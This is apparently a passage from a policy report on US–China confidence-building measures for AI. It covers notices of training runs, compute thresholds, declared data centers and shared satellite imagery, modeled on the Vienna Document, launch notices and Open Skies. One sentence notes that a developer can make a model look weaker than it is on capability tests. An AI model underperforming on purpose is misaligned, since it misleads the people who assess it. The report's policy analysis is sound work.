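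| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, current thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size that requires notice** | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Observers** | Optional | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |

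Later versions of the Vienna Document also limited the size and frequency of exercises. Under the 1999 text, reproduced by the archive CVCE (2005), a state may hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in three years. This limit is a form of arms control rather than a confidence-building measure like the notices and calendars.

### Exercises just under the threshold

States soon adjusted their exercises to the Stockholm rules. A Czechoslovak military journal, Vojenské rozhledy (1988), compared the plans governments had submitted with the exercises of 1986 and found that the number of exercises large enough to report had fallen from 30 to 17. It accused some NATO countries of redesigning their training to avoid giving notice. The West German army had cut divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 people, and planned only four above 13,000 for 1987, down from seven the year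 before.

A Warsaw Pact journal was not a neutral source, and armies also shrink exercises to save money. Still, exercises of 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers are what one would expect if planners were trying to stay below the threshold, which suggests that NATO's advisers were wrong about the compromise. Such avoidance did limited harm, because 12,000 soldiers are less useful for a surprise attack than 20,000.

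A state could avoid reporting a large exercise by dividing it only on paper. The Stockholm rules counted troops in the same exercise under "a single operational command", so a government could put neighboring exercises under separate commands and report none of them. Western officials suspected Russia of something similar in September 2017. Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, just short of the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Some NATO estimates were several times higher.

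The rules also exempt snap exercises, which commanders order without warning to test their troops' readiness, from advance notice. A state must report one only when the troops set out, and must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, as Russian soldiers without insignia were beginning to seize Crimea. By late 2020, both Russian and Western forces were holding more of these exercises near borders, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*.

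In 2021 Russia went from using gaps in the Vienna Document to refusing to cooperate. Under the document, a state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation and then call a meeting. The Arms Control Association notes that numerous states tried this in April and December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine. They got no explanation that satisfied them. In January 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus for a joint exercise, and a Russian deputy defense minister promised that it would stay below the Vienna thresholds. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops. On 24 February some of the troops in Belarus crossed the border toward Kyiv.

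No confidence-building measure could have stopped Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Russia's assurances did not deceive the American and British officials who publicly predicted it. They based their predictions mostly on satellite images and other intelligence, so the Vienna Document deserves little of the credit. At most, Russia's refusal to explain its troop buildup ruled out an innocent interpretation that a few governments still hoped for.

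By then the rules were also out of date, because they dealt almost entirely with ground forces. Russia proposed changes several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies were not interested. When NATO members came to support changes later in the decade, Russia refused. An AI agreement that needs both sides' consent to change a threshold could easily get stuck in the same way.

### The 1988 missile launch agreement

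On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a much narrower agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988). It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of these missiles, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new one. For a submarine launch, the sender can name just a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, which helps keep the submarine's position secret. The notice does not have to include the purpose of the launch or the type of missile.

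The two sides had already drafted very similar wording for START, a far larger treaty on strategic weapons. According to a statement from the day of signing, held by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States proposed taking this provision out and agreeing on it separately. The two sides did not sign START until 1991.

Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption to the launch agreement since it began. Russia stopped implementing New START in 2023 but says it has continued to send launch notices. In November 2024 it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The commander of Russia's missile forces also said that both countries send the notices, in TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*. Most of the evidence on compliance is confidential, but neither government has publicly accused the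 other of skipping a notice. This supports the narrow claim for CBMs, because the notices apparently continued even though relations by 2024 were about as hostile as they had been since the Cold War.

More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where their officers would share early-warning data, and to report launches of space rockets and shorter-range missiles as well. Alberque and colleagues write that the plans stalled over missile defense, funding, liability and taxes. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have tended to fail.

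A notice is also useless if it does not reach the people monitoring for launches. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009. It has resisted a formal one with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. The military memoranda that China and the United States signed in 2014 were voluntary. But in 2024 China notified the United States before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific.

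Launch notices probably lasted because states gain so little by cheating on them. A missile launch cannot be scaled down to stay under a notification threshold, and early-warning satellites will detect it anyway, so a state reveals little by announcing a launch and would quickly be caught if it did not. Governments also control the missiles. A training run is more like a military exercise, since it can be almost any size and outsiders may not notice it. Private companies would also have to supply the information about training runs, a difficulty that neither of the older schemes faced.

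### Three proposals for AI

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) models his proposal on a 1971 US–Soviet agreement that required each side to report nuclear accidents and to announce missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. He suggests that a US–China agreement on AI incidents could require each side to give notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. His main subject is a hotline, and he does not specify what would make a run major or how anyone would check a notice.

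Daley works through a much more demanding case, which he offers as a way to study the problems, not as a draft treaty. The United States and China would set a threshold for training compute and forbid any run above it unless the developer declared it and accepted monitoring. Declared runs could be of any size. National laws would require AI labs, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and if it found discrepancies, it could ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits. Daley also wants a process for challenges that works during training, because a rival that learns of a run only after the model is finished has had no warning.

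The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

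| | Ruhl | Daley | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the duty** | A "major" run or a new military AI system | A run above an agreed FLOP level | A run above 10²² FLOP |
| **What the state or developer must do** | Give notice | Declare the run and accept monitoring | Get approval; no runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| **How others check** | Not specified | Tamper-evident records, chip inventories, managed access | Inspectors and monitored chips |
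| **Caps the size of runs** | No | No | Yes |

Scher and colleagues want an arms control agreement but propose building up to it in stages. Advance notice would fit well in an early stage because it would create the reporting channels and chip records that a later limit would need. Governments and companies could refuse for the same reason, since a developer that expects its notices to become the basis for a ban has a strong motive not to file them. Negotiators might therefore do better to keep notices separate from limits, as Washington did with launch notices in 1988.

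### Writing an AI notice

The notification trigger should be hard to avoid. A single FLOP threshold would encourage developers to keep runs just below it, as the West German army apparently did with its exercises. Under the Vienna Document, meeting any one of several triggers is enough to require notification. An AI rule could likewise cover any run that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or uses more than 20,000 advanced chips for over a week. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the second trigger would come to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could still avoid both triggers, but only with a smaller or slower run.

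All the operations used to train a model should be counted together, wherever they take place. Otherwise a developer could train one model at four sites and count it as four small runs. Splitting matters more for training runs than it did for military exercises, because battalions spread across distant training grounds are less useful for an attack, while a model trained at several sites may be just as capable as one trained at a single site.

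Notification is harder when companies train models on chips in other countries. The Stockholm Document required the state hosting an exercise to report it even if none of its own troops took part, and states that sent troops also had to report. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could not bind a third country where a Chinese or American company rents computing power, so each government would have to report its own companies' large training runs abroad.

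AI programs could also give notice of the opening of a very large cluster, much as the Stockholm agreement covered the arrival of troops as well as the exercise they came for. Satellites are likely to reveal a new data center long before a training run starts there, so a rival's analysts will probably ask about the data center first, and this notice would give them the information they need.

Timing the notice is difficult because a training run can be shorter than the notice period for a military exercise. At the rate above, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. But companies have to reserve that many chips well in advance, so a month's notice should be possible. Notices could also have a validity period, as in the 1988 agreement. Training runs often slip or crash, so a period of several weeks would avoid repeated corrections.

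An annual calendar of planned training runs would also help. If a government tells other governments in November that a company plans a very large run the following summer, the run is harder to mistake for a reaction to an event in June. Companies would dislike the calendar because it gives competitors a hint about their products. It would have to stay between governments and allow for changes of plan, as the Stockholm calendars did.

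Applying the 72-hour exemption for snap exercises to AI training runs would be a mistake. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ operations in that time, so a developer could finish a reportable run before the exemption expired.

The notice could be short, giving only the developer, planned start, expected duration, approximate training compute and location. Location is the most sensitive item because of the risk of sabotage. The 1988 agreement let a state be vague about the location of launches from submarines but not from land. Governments could similarly name data centers that are already public and give only a region for the rest. But if a rival has found a particular building, a vague notice will not explain it, and the government would have to choose between keeping the site secret and reassuring the rival.

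The architecture, training data and methods should stay out. A statement of purpose is optional, since it would be cheap talk.

Companies would report to their own government, and one office in each capital would exchange the notices. The United States and the Soviet Union set up centers for exchanging notices in 1987, with their own translators and experts, and launch notices still go through them. Given the Norwegian rocket incident, it would be sensible to require each office to pass notices to the intelligence analysts who track data centers and to confirm that it has done so.

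The duty to give notice must also cover military and intelligence agencies. A crash program would probably be run by a government or by a company under government orders, so a scheme limited to commercial models would miss the training runs that rivals fear most. A notice could leave out the agency's name to protect the agency.

A rival can check some of a notice without inspectors. If the notice gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 50,000 chips, the run should last about 29 days, and a cluster that draws full power for roughly that long fits the notice. Full power for three months would prove little, because the company may be using the chips to serve customers after training. A final report of the total compute, sent soon after the run, would make such comparisons easier. The failed plans of 2000 included a similar report within 48 hours of each missile launch. Ruling out an undeclared run somewhere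 else is much harder, and a rival would need the kind of records Daley describes to do it.

### What developers already tell their own governments

Existing laws require developers to disclose some of this information, although none was written to reassure a foreign rival. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can come before training ends. The duty has applied since August 2025 and extends to American and Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's separate requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes.

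California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other changes. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they do not have to give notice of the training run. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest companies must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

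The closest thing to a notification scheme was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Ruhl cited as a precedent while it was still in force. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their ongoing and planned training, their protections for the finished model, and their safety test results to the federal government. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

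In China, companies have to register many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The government therefore learns about finished products but may not learn about training runs in advance.

Two governments that wanted to exchange notices would therefore still have to make new rules at home, but they would not have to design the reporting forms from scratch. The revoked American order covered both training runs and computing clusters, and officials spent more than a year working out what companies could reasonably report. For a rival, its biggest omission was that it required reports from companies but not from the government's own laboratories.

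### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a result takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it will take

*C* / *gᵗ*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The table starts with a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

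| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

European governments took 17 years, from the 1975 Helsinki Final Act to the 1992 version of the Vienna Document, to lower the threshold for notifying each other of military exercises from 25,000 troops to 9,000. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a compute threshold for AI training runs would have to fall by the same proportion about every seven months to keep covering the same level of capability.

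California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is already too high to catch some leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An agreement with the same threshold would not have required notice for those models.

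Kaplan added in the same article that public estimates of the Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Under a notification scheme, such overestimates could cause false alarms. A Chinese analyst who believed one of them would expect a notice, and might take its absence as evidence that the company or the American government was hiding the run.

Apart from efficiency, another problem is that it may be unclear where one training run ends and the next begins, because developers now improve a model in several rounds after its first long run. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 5 × 10²⁵ on further training six months later. Neither stage reaches the 10²⁶ threshold alone, but the model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. The remedy is to add up the operations from every stage, as California does, and to require a new notice whenever a model's total doubles.

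Gains from computation at the time of use are harder to deal with. Reasoning models do better when they run longer on a problem, so a company can get new abilities from a model it has already trained. Partly for this reason, Daley regards training compute as defensible to monitor for now but not as a permanent stand-in for capability.

Better methods of distributed training would also weaken the checks. Barnett worries that developers will learn to train dangerous models across many clusters, each too small to require monitoring. Possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces between sites. Both are much more intrusive than requiring advance notice of a training run.

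Barnett is concerned with preserving the ability to restrict AI, and an outdated threshold does much more damage to a ban than to a CBM. A ban fails if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, but a program can still use a notice to explain a huge cluster to a worried rival, whatever smaller clusters can do. Kaplan's article for Anthropic still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a rival will have reason to watch the largest sites for some time.

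Governments could also replace a fixed computing threshold with an annual list of the ten largest training runs each expects in its jurisdiction, updated as plans change. The list would keep pace with the industry without another negotiation, and developers would have no published threshold to stay under. It would still miss a breakthrough made with modest computing power.

### Notices about capabilities, internal use and automated research

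Governments could avoid the compute problem by giving notice of what a model can do. For example, two governments might agree to tell each other when a model first passes a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. This would cover a capable model however little computation its training used. But the tests come late in training or at its end, and a developer can make a model look weaker than it is. The results may also reveal to a rival where it is vulnerable.

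A capability notice can be alarming. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was in effect a public capability notice, and it seems to have worried Beijing enough to help restart talks. A government sending such a notice would need to include reassuring details, such as who could use the model and when the other country's companies would receive fixes for the flaws the model had found.

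Notice of internal deployment would cover the period when a company is using a model that outsiders do not know about. The summaries that large developers send to California are a start, though they concern risk and go only to the state. Notice of internal deployment would also be hard to verify. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, so satellite images may not reveal its use.

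Automated AI research is closest to what rival governments have most reason to fear, because a small lead might grow quickly if AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. Barnett points out that these systems could drive much of this improvement without any large training run. A government could report how much computing power its leading companies give to experiments that AI systems design and run with little human involvement. Companies would find this figure hard to define and even harder to disclose. A country that was well ahead would also have the most to lose by reporting it.

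For these reasons, a first agreement should probably cover only large clusters and training runs. Each government could add a yearly statement about the most capable models in internal use. The other side could not verify the statement at the time, but most models are eventually released or show up indirectly in products and research papers. After a few years, analysts could compare the old statements with what had since become public. If a government had lied, the other side would be much less likely to believe its next statement.

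## Open Skies flights and the observation of data centers from outside

Rival governments would find each other's notices of large clusters and training runs easier to believe if they could observe the sites themselves. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 opened most of Europe, Russia and North America to such flights. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty. Commercial satellites can photograph large data centers, and analysts can estimate from the images how much computing a site could do, but not what it is computing.

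### From Eisenhower's offer to the 1992 treaty

In 1955 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had satellites, and flights over each other's territory might have made both less dependent on worst-case estimates of the other's forces. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (September 2000) says the flights were also the only way for Washington to get some of the intelligence it wanted. Soviet leaders refused, arguing that the flights would simply legalize espionage. They also believed that the United States had more to gain, and they were probably right, since Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American bases and factories from newspapers and maps.

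President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test whether the Soviet government was serious about change, which it could show by opening its whole territory. When talks began in February 1990, the Soviet Union wanted to close large areas and to keep aircraft above 10,000 feet over cities and nuclear plants. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, it agreed to full coverage if flights over its territory used Soviet aircraft and sensors, so it could be sure they carried nothing unauthorized. The other governments preferred to bring their own planes but accepted the condition.

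The United States had wanted a treaty between the two alliances, but the Eastern Europeans did not want to rely on Soviet technology and were keen to fly over the Soviet Union themselves. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries therefore signed as individual states in March 1992. Russia and Belarus took years to ratify the treaty, and it did not enter into force until January 2002.

### One flight, step by step

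Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights and could not fly more missions abroad than that number. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, and other members had 12 or fewer. No state could use more than half of another's quota, so a single country could make at most two of the four flights Spain had to accept each year.

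If the United States wanted to fly over Russia, it gave notice at least 72 hours before its team arrived. The notice listed the people, the aircraft and the approximate distance, but the team disclosed the route only after landing. Russian officials then had four hours to accept the route or propose changes, and they could not use the changes to keep any point in the country out of view. The flight could start 24 hours after the team submitted its plan and had to end within 96 hours of the team's arrival.

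The Congressional Research Service explains the timing as a compromise. Three days' notice gave the host time to pause a sensitive exercise, but the host learned the route too late to hide a large formation of troops along it.

Before takeoff, the host country inspected the aircraft, including the sensor covers, which crews could remove only from outside. At least two host-country monitors and an interpreter joined the flight, and larger aircraft carried an extra monitor for each sensor station. The plane had to fly straight between the points in its flight plan and could not circle over sites of interest. Its cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 centimeters, its infrared scanner to 50 centimeters, and its radar to about three meters. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members, and the crew could not record radio or other electronic signals.

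The film stayed on board until the flight ended, and officials from both sides watched as it went into sealed containers. The host received a copy, and any other member could ask for one.

These rules addressed the trade-off between transparency and security. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, an analyst can see that a base is full of tanks but cannot make out the electronics on them. The host country knew what the cameras could record, observed their use, and kept copies of the visitor's pictures.

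### What the flights added to satellites

Even before the first treaty flight, most observers expected the flights to add little to what the two largest members already knew from their satellites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that companies now sell satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimeters, which is finer than the treaty allows. Aircraft do have a modest advantage, because satellites follow fixed orbits and clouds often block their view.

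The flights mattered more to members with few or no satellites. Former secretary of state George Shultz argued that the treaty was their only way to get timely overhead images. When Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine invited extra flights to help monitor the border. By October 2019 members had flown about 1,500 missions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and the United States had flown nearly three times as many over Russia as Russia had over the United States.

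Shared images also had a diplomatic use. A government that supports an accusation with a secret satellite picture reveals how good its satellites are, and the accused government can call the picture a fake. The accused government would find it much harder to dismiss a picture taken from a plane with its own officer on board.

American critics thought the treaty's risks outweighed its benefits. *Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty*, by Reif and Bugos (2020), quotes a report that the American position in late 2019 was that the treaty was "a danger to our national security". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in May 2020 that Russia appeared to be using the flights to help it aim conventional missiles at critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, according to the Arms Control Association. Some intelligence officials also feared that newer cameras would let Russia make up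 for its weak satellites. Defenders replied that Russia could buy sharper pictures on the open market. That answers the worry about cameras well, but it also weakens the case for the flights, because it means the big powers learned little from them that they could not learn elsewhere.

The members also argued repeatedly about access. In 2010 Russia began to refuse flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it had recognized as independent states. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometers of the border of a state that is not a member. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights. Russia limited flights over its heavily armed Kaliningrad region to 500 kilometers in 2014, and the United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in 2017. In 2018 the dispute with Georgia stopped the members from agreeing on quotas, and no regular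 flights took place.

The refusal that most damaged Open Skies as a confidence-building measure came in 2019, when Russia turned away an American and Canadian flight over one of its military exercises. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia cited flight safety and said the United States had rejected another slot. Whoever was right, the refusal kept outside observers from seeing a large exercise, which is when they most need to look.

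The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. The Biden administration decided the following May not to rejoin, and Russia left at the end of 2021. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that by then, many Western officials valued the flights more for building trust than for gathering intelligence. The broad claim for confidence-building measures is that they build trust, and this claim depends most on good relations. There is little evidence that the flights corrected particular misreadings, at least by the two countries that most feared each other.

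### Promises to leave satellites alone

Satellites have a better record. In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. After the first satellite photographs, a National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. The photographs corrected an American error that might otherwise have contributed to a much larger buildup, even though the Soviet Union had not agreed to be observed.

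The superpowers gave this kind of observation legal protection in 1972. In the treaty limiting missile defenses and the first agreement on strategic missiles, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors it used to check compliance. This ruled out blinding a satellite, for instance. They also agreed not to use deliberate concealment to defeat those sensors. Neither side had to change its usual construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built under a roof could continue to do so.

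*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 33 arms control agreements, all 10 clauses against interfering with monitoring and all 7 against concealment were in treaties between two states. This pattern comes from one dataset and has at least one exception. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe had 22 original parties and included both promises. Still, the record suggests that Washington and Beijing could make such promises to each other without waiting for a global AI treaty. Both have many satellites, so each would benefit from the other's promises.

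Clauses in Cold War treaties prohibited hiding whatever the treaty limited. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests similar commitments to protect the remote sensing of data centers. A confidence-building measure limits nothing, so the two governments would have to write down what should stay visible.

### Estimating a data center's capacity

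A data center turns almost all the electricity its chips use into heat, and most large AI sites remove the heat with equipment that stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research group uses that fact to estimate a site's computing power. Its analysts look for three features that together set an AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products then gives the heat that each unit can remove, and

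IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the speed of one chip gives the site's computing power, which Epoch AI often expresses as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

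At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images over time | When builders clear land, finish roofs and add equipment | Free images are too coarse to count fans |
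| Cooling equipment | IT power | Some buildings have no visible fans, and analysts may mistake the type |
| Backup generators and substations | Roughly how much power the site is meant to use | The largest sites increasingly have less backup than their peak demand |
| Permits | Generator numbers, blueprints, owners, future plans | Plans change, and many local governments publish nothing |

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that value, but Epoch had adjusted the model using the same cases, so the agreement somewhat overstates its accuracy. The biggest mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at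 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The method also works in China, with wider margins of error. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a large campus in Inner Mongolia. Its buildings look almost identical, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye attributed 286 megawatts to four other buildings and concluded that three of them were running, partly because they saw what appeared to be water vapor over a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They estimated that the operating chips were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

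Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing which chips a site contains. On 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Its estimate of the site's power barely changed. The analysts had revised their view of which chips were inside, something satellite images could not have shown them.

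Even careful observers miss a lot. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Governments with their own spies and satellites will do better, but their analysts also read the published figures, and such a wide spread leaves room for alarming guesses.

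### Colossus 2

The best-documented very large site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It had about 946 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and company filings imply that it had about 440,000 recent Nvidia chips. That is 2.15 kilowatts per chip, including servers and networking. The chips could in theory perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second using 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses.

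Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation needs an assumption about how much of the theoretical speed they achieve. With 40%, the site performs 8.8 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

8.8 × 10²⁰ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations

At that rate the site passes 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for frontier models, in about 32 hours.

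| How the site is used | Training operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One training run on all the chips | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 32 hours |
| The same run with 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 63 hours |
| One run on a tenth of the chips | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 13 days |
| All the chips answering customers' questions | None | Never |

If the number of chips were wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the first answer would be between 23 and 44 hours. The error in measuring the site therefore matters much less than the uncertainty about its use. The estimate gives the largest training run a site could complete in a given time, but the site may be doing no training at all.

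SpaceXAI owns the site's chips but shares them with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, so no single user has the whole site. The division of computing power among tenants is often secret. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns against assuming that a data center is used for a single training run, or even that it runs at full power.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations could start and finish at Colossus 2 between two satellite images. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. If the run used a tenth of the chips for two weeks while the rest served customers, the heat from the roof would look much the same as before.

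Better sensors might help a little. Infrared images can show that a building is hot, and a meter on its power supply would record its energy use. Wasil and colleagues think investigators could convert that figure into a rough count of operations. A synchronized training run can also make a site's power demand swing sharply as thousands of chips compute and then pause together. But batteries can smooth out these swings, and Colossus 2 has a large battery facility next door. Investigators would probably need records from inside the building to find out what the chips are doing.

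The power figure alone can also be a misleading measure of computing capacity. In early November 2026, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 10% more IT power than Colossus 2 but roughly a quarter less computing power, because it used different chips. Any rule that counts chips would need regular revision, because chips keep getting faster. Those at Colossus 2 perform about five times as many operations a second as the ones in the earlier example of a notification rule.

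### Declared sites, visible equipment and shared images

An AI version of Open Skies could work without aircraft. Each government would list its large AI data centers and promise to leave their outdoor equipment visible, and the two governments would share a collection of images.

The list could cover every site with more than 100 megawatts of IT power, including sites under construction. It would give each site's location, operator, current power and the power expected a year later. A declaration would leave companies free to build whatever they liked, so it would be much less demanding than the plan Barnett describes, in which governments would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored data centers so that they could restrict training.

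The promise not to conceal should follow the language of 1972. Builders would not cover cooling equipment or disguise a data center as a factory to mislead satellite observers, and neither government would dazzle or jam satellites. Ordinary designs would remain acceptable. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. In such cases the owner could state the building's power, since satellite images would not reveal it.

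To produce the shared images, each government could order commercial satellite pictures of an equal number of the other's sites every month and send copies to the other side. Monthly pictures would not be excessive, because a site can grow quickly. Colossus 2 roughly doubled its capacity between early April and mid-June 2026. Each side should also be able to add its own images of the same sites, because Beijing may not trust an American satellite company and Washington may not trust a Chinese one. Epoch AI finds images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less most useful for identifying cooling equipment, and many commercial satellites already provide them.

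The main benefit of shared images would be the chance to correct mistakes. If Chinese analysts had mistaken the Wisconsin condensers for cooling towers, they might have reported a 1.5-gigawatt site to their leaders. With a shared image, an American engineer could point out the error in an afternoon. The two governments would also need an agreed guide to reading the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read them.

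Beijing might object much as Moscow did in 1955. American companies file permits and brief investors, and Musk has posted the size of his clusters on social media. China would therefore learn little about the United States from a declaration, while the United States would learn more about China. Declaring chips would be especially awkward, because a list of what is inside each building would help American officials decide which exports to restrict next. Epoch AI believes the Wuhu site contains more than 80,000 Nvidia H20s alongside Huawei's own chips. Power figures alone would be easier for China to accept, but they would leave as much uncertainty as there is about Wuhu.

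China could also benefit. The Horinger campus had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and a government that is behind and fears that its rival might panic or attack has a reason to show that it has no enormous hidden project. But it also has a reason to hide its weakness, and which reason matters more will depend on how much China fears sabotage.

Pompeo's complaint about infrastructure would also come up. Pictures that show how much power a site uses also show the substation and the cooling equipment, and an attacker could disable the site by hitting either. The locations of the largest sites are already public, so listing them would add little risk. Listing undiscovered military sites would be more dangerous, and a state could reasonably refuse to give their exact positions. But omitting them altogether would leave a serious gap, because a rival worried about a crash program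 would look for it there first.

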